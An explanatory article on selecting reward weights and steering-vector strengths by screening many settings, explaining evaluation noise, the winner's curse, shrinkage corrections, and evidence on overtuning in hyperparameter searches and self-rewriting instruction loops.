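# Selecting reward weights or steering strengths by screening many settings: overfitting and hidden interactions

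## What reward weights, steering strengths and screens are

Developers of language models have to choose many numbers that they can't derive from theory, such as reward weights and steering strengths. Reward weights set how much each part of a reward counts during training. Steering strengths set how hard a developer pushes a model's internal state in some direction while the model runs. Developers usually choose these numbers with a screen, in which they try different values, score each one and keep the one that scores best. A setting is one complete choice of the numbers under test, such as a set of reward weights, or one layer and one strength for steering.

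### Weighted rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward function gives each response a number, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Developers usually want several things from a response at once. They therefore score each of them separately and add up the scores:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the components of the reward, and w₁ to wₖ are the reward weights. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths problems with three components: correctness (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0), format (1 if the answer is where the grading program looks for it) and length (1 if the response stays under a word limit). With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.3, a correct, well-formatted but long response earns 1.2, while a wrong, well-formatted, short one earns 0.5. If the developer raises the length weight to 1.5, the wrong response earns 1.7,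 so training now favours it over the correct one. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in models that answer questions about videos. With a weak length reward, the model pads its output with redundant events, and with a strong one, it becomes concise before it becomes accurate.

In practice, rewards often have more parts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, train an emotion-recognition model on six components, each scaled between 0 and 1, with weights from 0.5 for format to 4.0 for accuracy. They found these weights by a "coarse grid search on a validation subset", which is a screen. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of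 that division, doubling every weight changes practically nothing. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so three weights leave only two numbers to choose.

Reward weights act on a model only through training, so each new set of weights normally needs a new training run. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, repeated GRPO from the same saved copy of the model under three alternative sets of weights, then once more with one component removed. The data, training budget and evaluation stayed fixed. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) varied a single reward weight for a search agent and trained a separate model for each value tried between 0 and 0.5. Screens of reward weights tend to be small because testing every combination of even five values for each of two weights would take 25 training runs.

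### Steering vectors

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these lists. To build one, a developer collects texts that show some trait and texts that lack it, runs both through the model, averages the activations at a given layer over each collection and subtracts:

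v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without the trait)

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) build vectors for five traits this way. One trait is short-sightedness. A typical question for it offers a choice between a quiz now that pays $1 per correct answer and a quiz next week that pays $2. The model processes the question once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Because the question is the same both times, the subtraction cancels most of its content and leaves mainly the difference between the two kinds of answer.

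To use the vector, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations at the chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α is the steering strength. The model is unsteered at α = 0. Positive values push it towards the trait, and negative values push it away. Large values damage the text, so *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) accepts a combination of layer and strength only if the outputs average at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

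Steering does not change the model's parameters. The developer computes the vectors once, and then only has to generate new outputs from the same model to test each strength. Trying a steering setting therefore takes far less compute than trying a new set of reward weights, and a steering screen can include a hundred settings or more.

### How a screen works

Whatever the quantity, most screens follow the same steps:

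1. List the settings to try.
2. Score each of them on the same questions or tasks.
3. Keep the setting with the highest score.
4. Report a number for it.

The score from step 2 should not be reported in the last step, because it also decided which setting won. Developers therefore keep three kinds of data apart. They use training data to change the model's parameters or build the steering vector. The selection set, which many papers call the validation set, consists of the questions, tasks or runs whose scores decide the winner. The held-out set is used for neither training nor selection. Hundia and colleagues, for instance, split each of their multiple-choice datasets into 300 examples for training, 50 for selection and 50 for the final test. They choose the layer and strength on the selection set and report accuracy on the test set. If a developer consults a "test set" while choosing a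 strength, it becomes a selection set, whatever the file is called.

A developer wants to know a setting's true score, which is the average it would reach over unlimited data of the intended kind. A screen gives only a measured score, which estimates the true score with some error.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the error comes from which questions the evaluation happens to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that the developer could have asked. Another sample might have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead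 of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise, but not the variance that comes from the draw of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely token, because the developer then measures a different behaviour and the variation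 between questions may grow.

If there is no answer key, the judge that grades the outputs, often a second language model, adds further noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for plainly unequal answers. But neighbouring settings in a screen often produce outputs that are just as close.

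Judges also differ consistently from one another, and adding questions does not average those differences out. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of benchmark scores under the default set-up. This matters less for a screen, because a judge that scores every setting too high by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. The ranking is distorted when the judge's bias depends on the setting, for example if the judge gives longer answers higher scores and some settings produce longer answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging within one design reduces noise from questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs, but the effects of the model, the temperature and the scoring method shrink only with averaging over several designs.

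Screens of reward weights have one more source of noise, the training seed. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. *WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to find the on-screen element that an instruction refers to. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts a run used, their order, and the sampling of responses during training. Across three GRPO runs that differed only in the seed, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points over three seeds.

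These numbers are small, but they are larger in some other setups. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports training with an accuracy and a format reward, where the spread in held-out accuracy over seven seeds was 0.6 points under GRPO and 2.2 points under the paper's proposed method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one configuration of a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters, of which two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. Three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens, but they suggest that a good set of reward weights can be passed over in a screen because of one unlucky run.

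Each set of reward weights has its own training run, so seed noise differs between settings, and adding more questions doesn't remove it. In a steering screen, all settings use the same trained model, so the noise comes mainly from the questions, the sampled outputs and the judge, if there is one.

### Standard errors, and a running example

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show if one repeated the measurement many times with fresh questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, with one answer to each, Miller gives the formula

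SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This covers the draw of questions and the sampling of outputs, but not the training seed or a judge's consistent preferences. It assumes that the questions are unrelated. If many concern the same passage, the real error is larger, up to three times as large in one reading-comprehension benchmark that Miller examined.

The running example is a steering screen with the dimensions that Hundia and colleagues used. It covers 22 layers (10 to 31) and five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), which gives 110 settings. At each setting, the steered model answers the same 50 multiple-choice questions, and the setting's accuracy is the share of its answers that show the trait. The screen requires 5,500 short answers and no training.

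Suppose one setting gets 35 of the 50 questions right, an accuracy of 70%. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 57% to 83%. The developer would need 2,100 questions to reduce the standard error to one point.

With so few questions, even this interval misses the true accuracy somewhat more often than it should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with known true accuracies that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the truth only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The formula fails altogether at the extremes, where a setting with 50 right answers out of 50 gets a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that still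 works in small samples. The Wilson interval runs from about 56% to 81% for 35 out of 50, and from about 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

A screen compares settings, so the error of a difference matters more than the error of a single score. If two settings with accuracies near 70% were tested on separate sets of 50 questions, their difference would have a standard error of about 9.2 points. In the example, all settings are tested on the same questions, and a question that is hard under one setting tends to be hard under another, so part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two settings' scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 6.5 points. Wang's measurements on many pairs of models support a similar rule of thumb, that the difference between two models' scores is about as noisy as one model's score. The error may be smaller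 for very similar settings, because their scores may be more closely correlated. Still, a gap of 6 points between two rows of the results table is often no more than one standard error.

The scores are also coarse. With 50 questions, only 51 different accuracies are possible, so some of the 110 settings must tie. The table will also have a top row even if no setting is truly better than the others.

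The highest score in a screen tends to overstate how good the winning setting is. A high measured score is partly luck, so choosing the highest one also selects for luck. This upward bias is known as the winner's curse. A different setting might also win if the developer changed the questions, the training seed, or a quantity that was held fixed throughout the screen and may interact with the one being tested.

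## Why the winning score is usually too high

The winner's curse arises even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose two settings both have a true accuracy of 70%, and noise makes each score either 65% or 75% with equal chances. Testing only one setting gives 70% on average, which is correct. A developer who tests both and keeps the higher score gets 75% in three of the four possible cases, and 65% only if both settings score low. The winning score therefore averages 72.5%, which is 2.5 points too high because the developer selected the higher score.

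More settings give more chances for a large lucky error, so the bias grows with the length of the list. If K settings have the same true score, and their errors are independent and normal with standard error e, the top score exceeds the truth on average by

κ(K) × e

Here κ(K) is the average highest value among K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. There is no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing it and fits a polynomial in the logarithm of K that closely matches the exact values. The polynomial gives 2.54 for 110 draws. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) is only an upper bound and gives 3.07.

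κ(K) grows slowly. It is 2.29 for 55 settings, 2.54 for 110 and 2.78 for 220, so a developer who cuts the list in half removes only a tenth of the bias. Halving the noise removes half of it, but takes four times as many questions.

The winning score is also too high when a developer screens only a few settings. If a developer trains one model with each of four equally good sets of reward weights, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the highest score will be about 0.7 points too high on average, even with unlimited test questions.

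### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the analyst should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average.

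They also simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the original figures. With a gap of one standard deviation of the noise, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the 2006 paper. With a gap of two, the analyst picks correctly 92% of the time, and the overestimate falls to 0.21. The bias is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong pick loses the least value.

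*The Optimizer's Curse* cites earlier work on the same problem. Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) covers competitive bidding, where the company that wins an auction is often the one that overestimated the prize the most. A 1974 note by Brown covers investment projects that earn less than forecast, and Harrison and March (1984) wrote of "postdecision surprises". Animal breeders had an equation for the problem before any of these papers. If a breeder selects parents that exceed the herd's average by S, the offspring exceed it by only R = h²S, where h² is the share of the variation that animals pass on. The rest of the parents' advantage came from luck or good feeding. The same equation describes a screen, with true scores in place of inherited traits.

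### How much of a lead is real

In most screens the settings do differ. Suppose their true scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each measured score adds an independent error with standard error e. The measured scores then have a variance of s² + e², so the winner's expected lead over the average setting is

measured lead = κ(K) × √(s² + e²)

Only part of that lead is real. Of the total variance s² + e², true differences contribute s², and on average the same share of any setting's lead is true. For a setting with measured score x, the expected true score is

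m + h²(x − m), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

This is shrinkage towards the mean: the developer pulls each score back towards the average, and pulls harder the noisier the scores are. For the winner it gives

true lead = κ(K) × s²/√(s² + e²)

overstatement = κ(K) × e²/√(s² + e²)

If there is no noise, the overstatement is zero. If there are no true differences, the true lead is zero and the overstatement is κ(K) × e, as before.

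In the running example, a developer tests 110 steering settings on the same 50 questions, and an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points. Suppose first that all the settings are equally good and their errors are independent. The winner then looks 2.54 × 6.5 ≈ 16 points better than average. It scores about 86%, and its true accuracy is 70%. (The normal curve is only an approximation for accuracies on 50 questions. The exact binomial calculation gives 15.5 points.)

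If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured ones have a standard deviation of √(25 + 42) ≈ 8.2, and the winner's expected measured lead is 2.54 × 8.2 ≈ 21 points. The share h² is 25/67, or 37%, so the expected true lead is about 8 points and the overstatement is about 13 points.

The screen was still worth running, because the setting it picked has a true accuracy 8 points above the average. If the developer could see the true accuracies, the best of the 110 settings would be 2.54 × 5 ≈ 13 points above the average.

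With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The winner then appears to lead by 14 points but actually leads by 12, an overstatement of 2 points. Selecting with the larger set also yields a better setting, by about 4 points on average. In this example, using ten times as many questions cuts the noise to a third but the overstatement to less than a sixth, because real differences between settings begin to determine which one wins. If all 110 settings were equally good, the overstatement would shrink only as much as the noise does, from 16 points to 5.

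### Estimating the spread from the results table

A developer can make a rough estimate of s from the table of results. The variance of the 110 measured scores should be about s² + e², so subtracting e² leaves s². If the scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points and e is 6.5, then s is about √(67 − 42) = 5. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 6.5, noise alone can explain all the variation in the scores.

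The result depends on this estimate. Suppose the true spread is 5 points but the developer assumes 10. They then treat 70% of the winner's lead as real, when the right share is 37%, so after the correction they expect a lead of about 15 points instead of 8. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out in its account of Smith and Winkler's method that the correction doesn't remove the bias if the assumed distribution of true values is wrong.

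Steering makes one such mistake likely. High strengths can ruin the text, so a fifth of the settings might score 30 points below the rest. Including those settings raises s from 5 to 13 points, and the formula then gives 80% as the real share of any lead. The correct share among the working settings is still 37%, so a developer should leave out the broken ones before estimating the spread.

### Errors that settings share

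The figures for the running example are upper-end estimates because they treat the errors of the 110 settings as independent. The settings all use the same 50 questions, so they share part of their error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build this into the model. They study systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better, so their rewrites play the part of settings. They split the error into a part that all candidates share, with variance c², and a part that belongs to each candidate alone, with variance u². Together they make up the total, e² = c² + u². The shared part cancels when the developer compares candidates, so only u² belongs in the formulas for the winner's lead:

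measured lead = κ(K) × √(s² + u²)

overstatement = κ(K) × u²/√(s² + u²)

The shared part still makes the winner's score less certain, because the questions may have been too easy or too hard for every setting. But it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it adds no bias.

To find u², the developer compares the settings question by question. On each question, the difference between two settings is +1 if only the first is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. Let q be the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The variance of the difference on one question is then

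v = q − Δ²

and the variance of the measured difference over n questions is v/n. Questions that both settings get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to q and therefore no noise.

Suppose one setting beats another by 4 questions out of 50, a lead of 8 points. If their results differ on only those 4 questions, the standard error of the lead is √((0.08 − 0.0064)/50), or 3.8 points. If they differ on 20 questions, and the first setting wins 12 and loses 8, the standard error is 8.9 points. Both cases can have the same total scores, so the developer has to keep each setting's result on every question to tell them apart.

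Each setting contributes half of the variance of the difference, so u² is v/(2n). In the running example, suppose a typical pair of equally good settings differs on 21% of the questions, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for the error of a difference. Then u is 4.6 points, and half of the error variance is shared. The winner's expected lead changes as follows:

| True spread | Questions | Errors | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
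|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | independent | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| none | 50 | half shared | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 points | 50 | independent | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 points | 50 | half shared | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 points | 500 | independent | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 points | 500 | half shared | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Neighbouring settings, such as the same strength at layers 15 and 16, probably give matching results on more questions than distant settings do. If so, the 110 settings are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, which further reduces the overstatement in the winning score.

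Shared errors also affect the estimate of s. They don't add to the spread of scores within one table, so the amount to subtract from the variance of those scores is only u². In the half-shared case, that variance is about 25 + 21 = 46. If the developer subtracts the full 42, they estimate a true spread of 2 points instead of 5 and shrink the winner far too much. Hu and Tang report that they made this mistake in a pilot estimate and kept the resulting values only because they had already used them in finished experiments.

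In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The leaderboard listed 173 models at the time, with two tied for first at 79.2%. If all 173 models were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would be almost 5 points too high. They resampled the tasks, which preserves the correlations between models, and estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. In a simulation modelled on the same leaderboard, with known true scores, the average inflation was 1.4 points. These figures are lower partly because the models differ widely in ability, so only a few compete for first place. Even so, 0.9 points is more than the median improvement in the record in 2025, which was 0.8 points.

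Training seeds and answer sampling add separate noise to each setting's score, so comparing settings on the same questions does not cancel it.

### An inflated score can belong to the right setting

A winner whose score is 13 points too high may still be the best choice. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the "curse" lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. If every score is equally noisy and the developer has no prior reason to prefer any setting, shrinkage pulls all the scores towards the same average by the same factor. Their order stays the same, so the setting with the highest measured score also has the highest expected true score.

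The winning setting may well not be the best of the 110. For any fixed correlation below 1 between measured and true scores, the chance that the same setting ranks first on both falls towards zero as the number of settings grows. But the screen gives no reason to prefer another setting, so the developer should still use the winner, without trusting its measured score.

The top scorer can be the wrong choice if some settings have noisier scores than others. Smith and Winkler's analysis covers this case, and their Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism", can change the recommendation. Each setting k gets its own shrinkage factor:

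expected true score = m + (xₖ − m) × s²/(s² + eₖ²)

Suppose the settings' true accuracies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Setting A scores 80% on 50 questions, and setting B scores 75% on 500. Their standard errors are 6.5 and 2 points, so A's score should be shrunk further toward the average. A's expected true accuracy is 60 + 0.37 × 20 ≈ 67%, and B's is 60 + 0.86 × 15 ≈ 73%, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

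Some scores are noisier than others whenever a search tests promising settings on extra questions and then ranks them alongside settings it tested on fewer. Reward weights can also change how much training results vary between seeds. Weights with more variable results are more likely to get a very high score by chance, and so to be selected.

All of this assumes that each setting's score is right on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. In its simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment rule could raise employment. A standard method, which predicts each person's outcome with a statistical model and then optimises over the predictions, still estimated gains of around 60%. The paper also shows that splitting the data doesn't solve the problem in general,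 because the optimisation exploits systematic errors in the predictions as well as random ones.

Scoring against an answer key avoids this difficulty, because a simple average over random questions is an unbiased estimate of each setting's true score when the list of settings is fixed. The difficulty remains if the screen uses a judge that favours some settings, and grading fresh questions with the same judge will repeat the error.

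### When to replace a default

The choice changes again if the developer already has a default that has done well over many evaluations. The developer then needs to compare the new settings with that default, and the average new setting may be worse.

Let μ be the average true gain of the new settings over the default, so that μ is negative if most changes do harm. Their true gains have a standard deviation of s, and the measured gain g of a setting has an independent error with standard error e. The expected true gain is

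μ + h²(g − μ)

The developer should switch only if this is positive, which means

g > −μ × e²/s²

Hu and Tang take this threshold from Bayesian decision theory. Adopting any setting that scores higher, which means using a threshold of zero, is optimal only if μ, the average true effect of a change, is zero. The required gain rises with the noise and with the harm the average change does, and it falls as the true differences between settings grow.

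In the running example, suppose the new settings average 60% and the default has a well-established accuracy of 70%, so μ is −10 points. With s = 5 and e = 6.5, the threshold is 10 × 42/25 ≈ 17 points. The winner of the 110 settings is expected to score about 81%, an apparent gain of 11 points, but its expected true accuracy is only 68%, so the developer should keep the default. A winner with that score would still pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, which requires a gain of only 10.7 points if the developer ignores the other 109 settings. With 500 questions, the threshold drops to 1.7 points.

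In at least one kind of search, most changes appear to do harm. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. For a small model that sorts questions by type, later rewrites in their pilot runs lowered the score by an average of 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If two versions get different results on about 10% of the questions, a 16-question test has an error variance of about 62 squared points, and a rewrite must score roughly 12 points higher than the current instruction before it is more likely to help than harm. With 256 questions, the required gain is less than 1 point.

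In the same pilot, the first rewrite had an average effect of +5.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The threshold on 16 questions is about −5 points, so the developer should accept a first rewrite even if it scores slightly lower than the original. Steering strengths and reward weights may behave differently from instructions, so a developer would have to estimate μ and s for them from earlier screens.

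The simple threshold assumes independent errors. If the developer measures the default on the same questions as the new settings, the default's own error enters every measured gain. An unlucky default makes all 110 settings look better at once. Hu and Tang's general formula deals with this by separating a setting's lead over the other candidates from the average gain ḡ of all of them:

expected true gain = μ + (g − ḡ) × s²/(s² + u²) + (ḡ − μ) × s²/(s² + u² + Kc²)

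With 110 settings, the last factor is close to zero. If the average gain is higher than past experience suggests, then under the formula nearly all of the excess comes from an unluckily low score for the default. With μ = −10, s = 5 and the half-shared errors from the table, the winner appears about 7 points better than the default but is expected to be slightly worse.

Accepting a change only when the measured score improves also creates bias, even with just one candidate. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by one standard error, here 6.5 points. Noise will make it look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain is 3.4 points on average, about 10 points above the true effect.

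Small losses can then add up over repeated tuning. Suppose every proposed change lowers true accuracy by 2 points, and the developer tests one change per round on 50 fresh questions. With noise of 6.5 points, the developer will accept the change in 38% of rounds. After ten rounds, the developer will have recorded about four improvements and lost between 7 and 8 points of true accuracy. Testing several candidates per round makes acceptance more likely, so accuracy falls faster. If the developer instead reuses the same questions, a setting that won through luck keeps its lucky score, which makes it harder for the next candidate to beat.

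## How much screens mislead in practice

The formulas predict the bias from the amount of noise and the true spread. Two large sets of measurements show what happens in real searches, one for conventional machine-learning models and the other for language models that rewrite their own instructions.

### Overtuning and inflation

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed public records of searches over hyperparameters, which are numbers a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or reward weights. They examined how often a search ends with a worse setting than one it had already found, which they call overtuning.

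Suppose a developer tries three settings in this order:

| Step | Score on the selection set | True score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 2 | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| 3 | 70% | 61% | 9 points |

Each setting beats the previous one on the selection set, so each becomes the leader in turn, and the developer keeps the third. The definitions, rewritten here for scores where higher is better, are

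overtuning = (best true score of any leader so far) − (true score of the current leader)

relative overtuning = overtuning / (best true score of any leader so far − true score of the first setting)

Overtuning is 64 − 61 = 3 points. Relative overtuning is 3/(64 − 58) = 0.5, because the search gained 6 points and then lost half of them. At a relative overtuning of 1, the final setting is no better than the first, and above 1 it is worse.

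Schneider and colleagues call inflation meta-overfitting, and here it is 9 points for the final setting. Inflation can occur without overtuning. If the third setting had a true score of 65%, its measured score would still be 5 points too high, but the developer would have picked the best of the three.

Overtuning doesn't count settings that never had the top score during the screen. Suppose the developer also tries a fourth setting that scores 69% on the screen and has a true score of 68%. The developer passes it over, and overtuning stays at 3 points. Test regret, which compares the winner's true score with the highest true score among all settings tried, rises to 7 points.

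A search can also have no overtuning and still give a poor result. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one developer tries only one setting, so cannot overtune, and gets a true error of 35%. Another tries ten settings and overtunes by switching from one with a true error of 20% to one with 22%, but still ends up with the better model.

### How often searches lose what they gained

The data come from seven published studies of linear models, decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. Most use tabular data. Each study recorded every setting's score on both a selection set and a held-out set, so the analysis could retrace each search and check how the top-scoring settings performed on the held-out set.

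About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of the searches, relative overtuning was above 1, so the developer would have done better to keep the first setting.

These shares leave out about 38.5% of all searches, in which no leader beat the first setting by more than 0.001 on the held-out set (0.1 percentage points for accuracy). Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero. The 10% corresponds to about 6% of all searches. The overall share that ended below their starting point may be higher, because the excluded searches include those in which every later leader was truly worse than the first setting.

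Results differ widely between studies. One study of small neural networks found almost no overtuning, although each search covered 62,208 settings. In two others, more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began. The overall shares depend on how many searches each study contributed, so they can't be used to predict the outcome of any particular screen.

Noise in the held-out scores also affects the figures. Overtuning is the gap between the final setting's held-out score and the highest held-out score among the leaders. That highest score is partly luck, so some small cases of overtuning may be measurement error.

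Other measurements suggest that the typical loss is small. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared picking a model by its test score with picking it by its score on a separate selection set, using 58 classification datasets. Picking by test score gave a test score 0.11 points higher after two candidates and 0.27 points higher after 80. A bound based on the shortcut √(2 ln K) was 1.30 points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), which trained 36,000 model variants, found that tuning on the test set raised accuracy only mildly compared with the variation between data splits. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), results on the selection and test sets improved together, with only minor gaps late in the search.

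### What makes overtuning more likely

In one of the seven studies, Nagler and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data. They repeated each combination ten times on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to these searches and to a further set that used other search methods.

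The table converts their coefficients into multipliers. The odds are the chance of any overtuning divided by the chance of none. The last column covers only searches that overtuned.

| Change | Odds of overtuning | Typical relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| the same, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
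| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
| log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| HEBO instead of random search | × 1.09 | × 0.74 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | × 1.21 | × 0.77 |

More data helps in both respects, and so does cross-validation. The developer splits the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores is less noisy than the score from a single split.

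Overtuning was more frequent but smaller with log loss and ROC AUC than with accuracy. Log loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and ROC AUC on how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. One likely reason for the difference is that accuracy is coarse, so many settings tie and the top-scoring setting changes less often. With a finer metric, tiny differences can change which setting scores highest, but most of those changes do little harm to performance.

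HEBO and SMAC3 are forms of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which setting to try next. They overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. HEBO's winners were about 0.2 points closer to the best setting the search had tried. This doesn't prove the winners were better models, because each method tried different settings, and the paper warns against using this gap, called regret, to compare such searches.

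In the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 settings and are about the same at 500 as at 250. Stopping HEBO early reduced overtuning, but the final model was worse almost as often as it was better, because some searches stopped before they found a good setting. Drawing new data splits during the search helped only under some conditions.

The odds of overtuning were three to five times higher for the neural network and the two tree ensembles than for the elastic net, a linear model. These ratios are averages over the other conditions, because the statistical models used to estimate them contain no interactions. The raw results suggest that interactions exist, since cross-validation removed much of the overtuning in the flexible algorithms, while the elastic net had little overtuning to begin with.

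### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured inflation in loops with much smaller selection sets. In each round, a language model is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on the selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Each run uses the same selection set for all 20 rounds, and 600 other questions serve only to measure true accuracy.

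The main study used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design in writing before the first run. The table shows averages over eight runs with greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 |
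|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This drop in overestimation was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it was just short of significance. On Banking77, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points during the run while true accuracy fell slightly.

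Larger selection sets always made the scores more accurate but didn't always lead to a better instruction. On TREC, selecting with 256 questions produced clearly larger true gains than selecting with 16. On GSM8K the difference was within the noise, and on Banking77 no selection set led to a real improvement, probably because few rewrites were better than the original.

Starting from a good instruction makes the problem easier to miss. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 questions, the loops' reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. All these figures are averages over eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

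### Do the formulas predict the right amount?

Hu and Tang tested the selection model on 72 rewrites that the loops had accepted in the first round. For the model's inputs, they estimated true effects from a separate pilot and noise from each run's own scores. With 16 questions, the measured gain was 9.1 points too high on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the measured overstatement was 3.2 points and the predicted one was 3.8. With 256 questions, they were 0.1 and 1.3.

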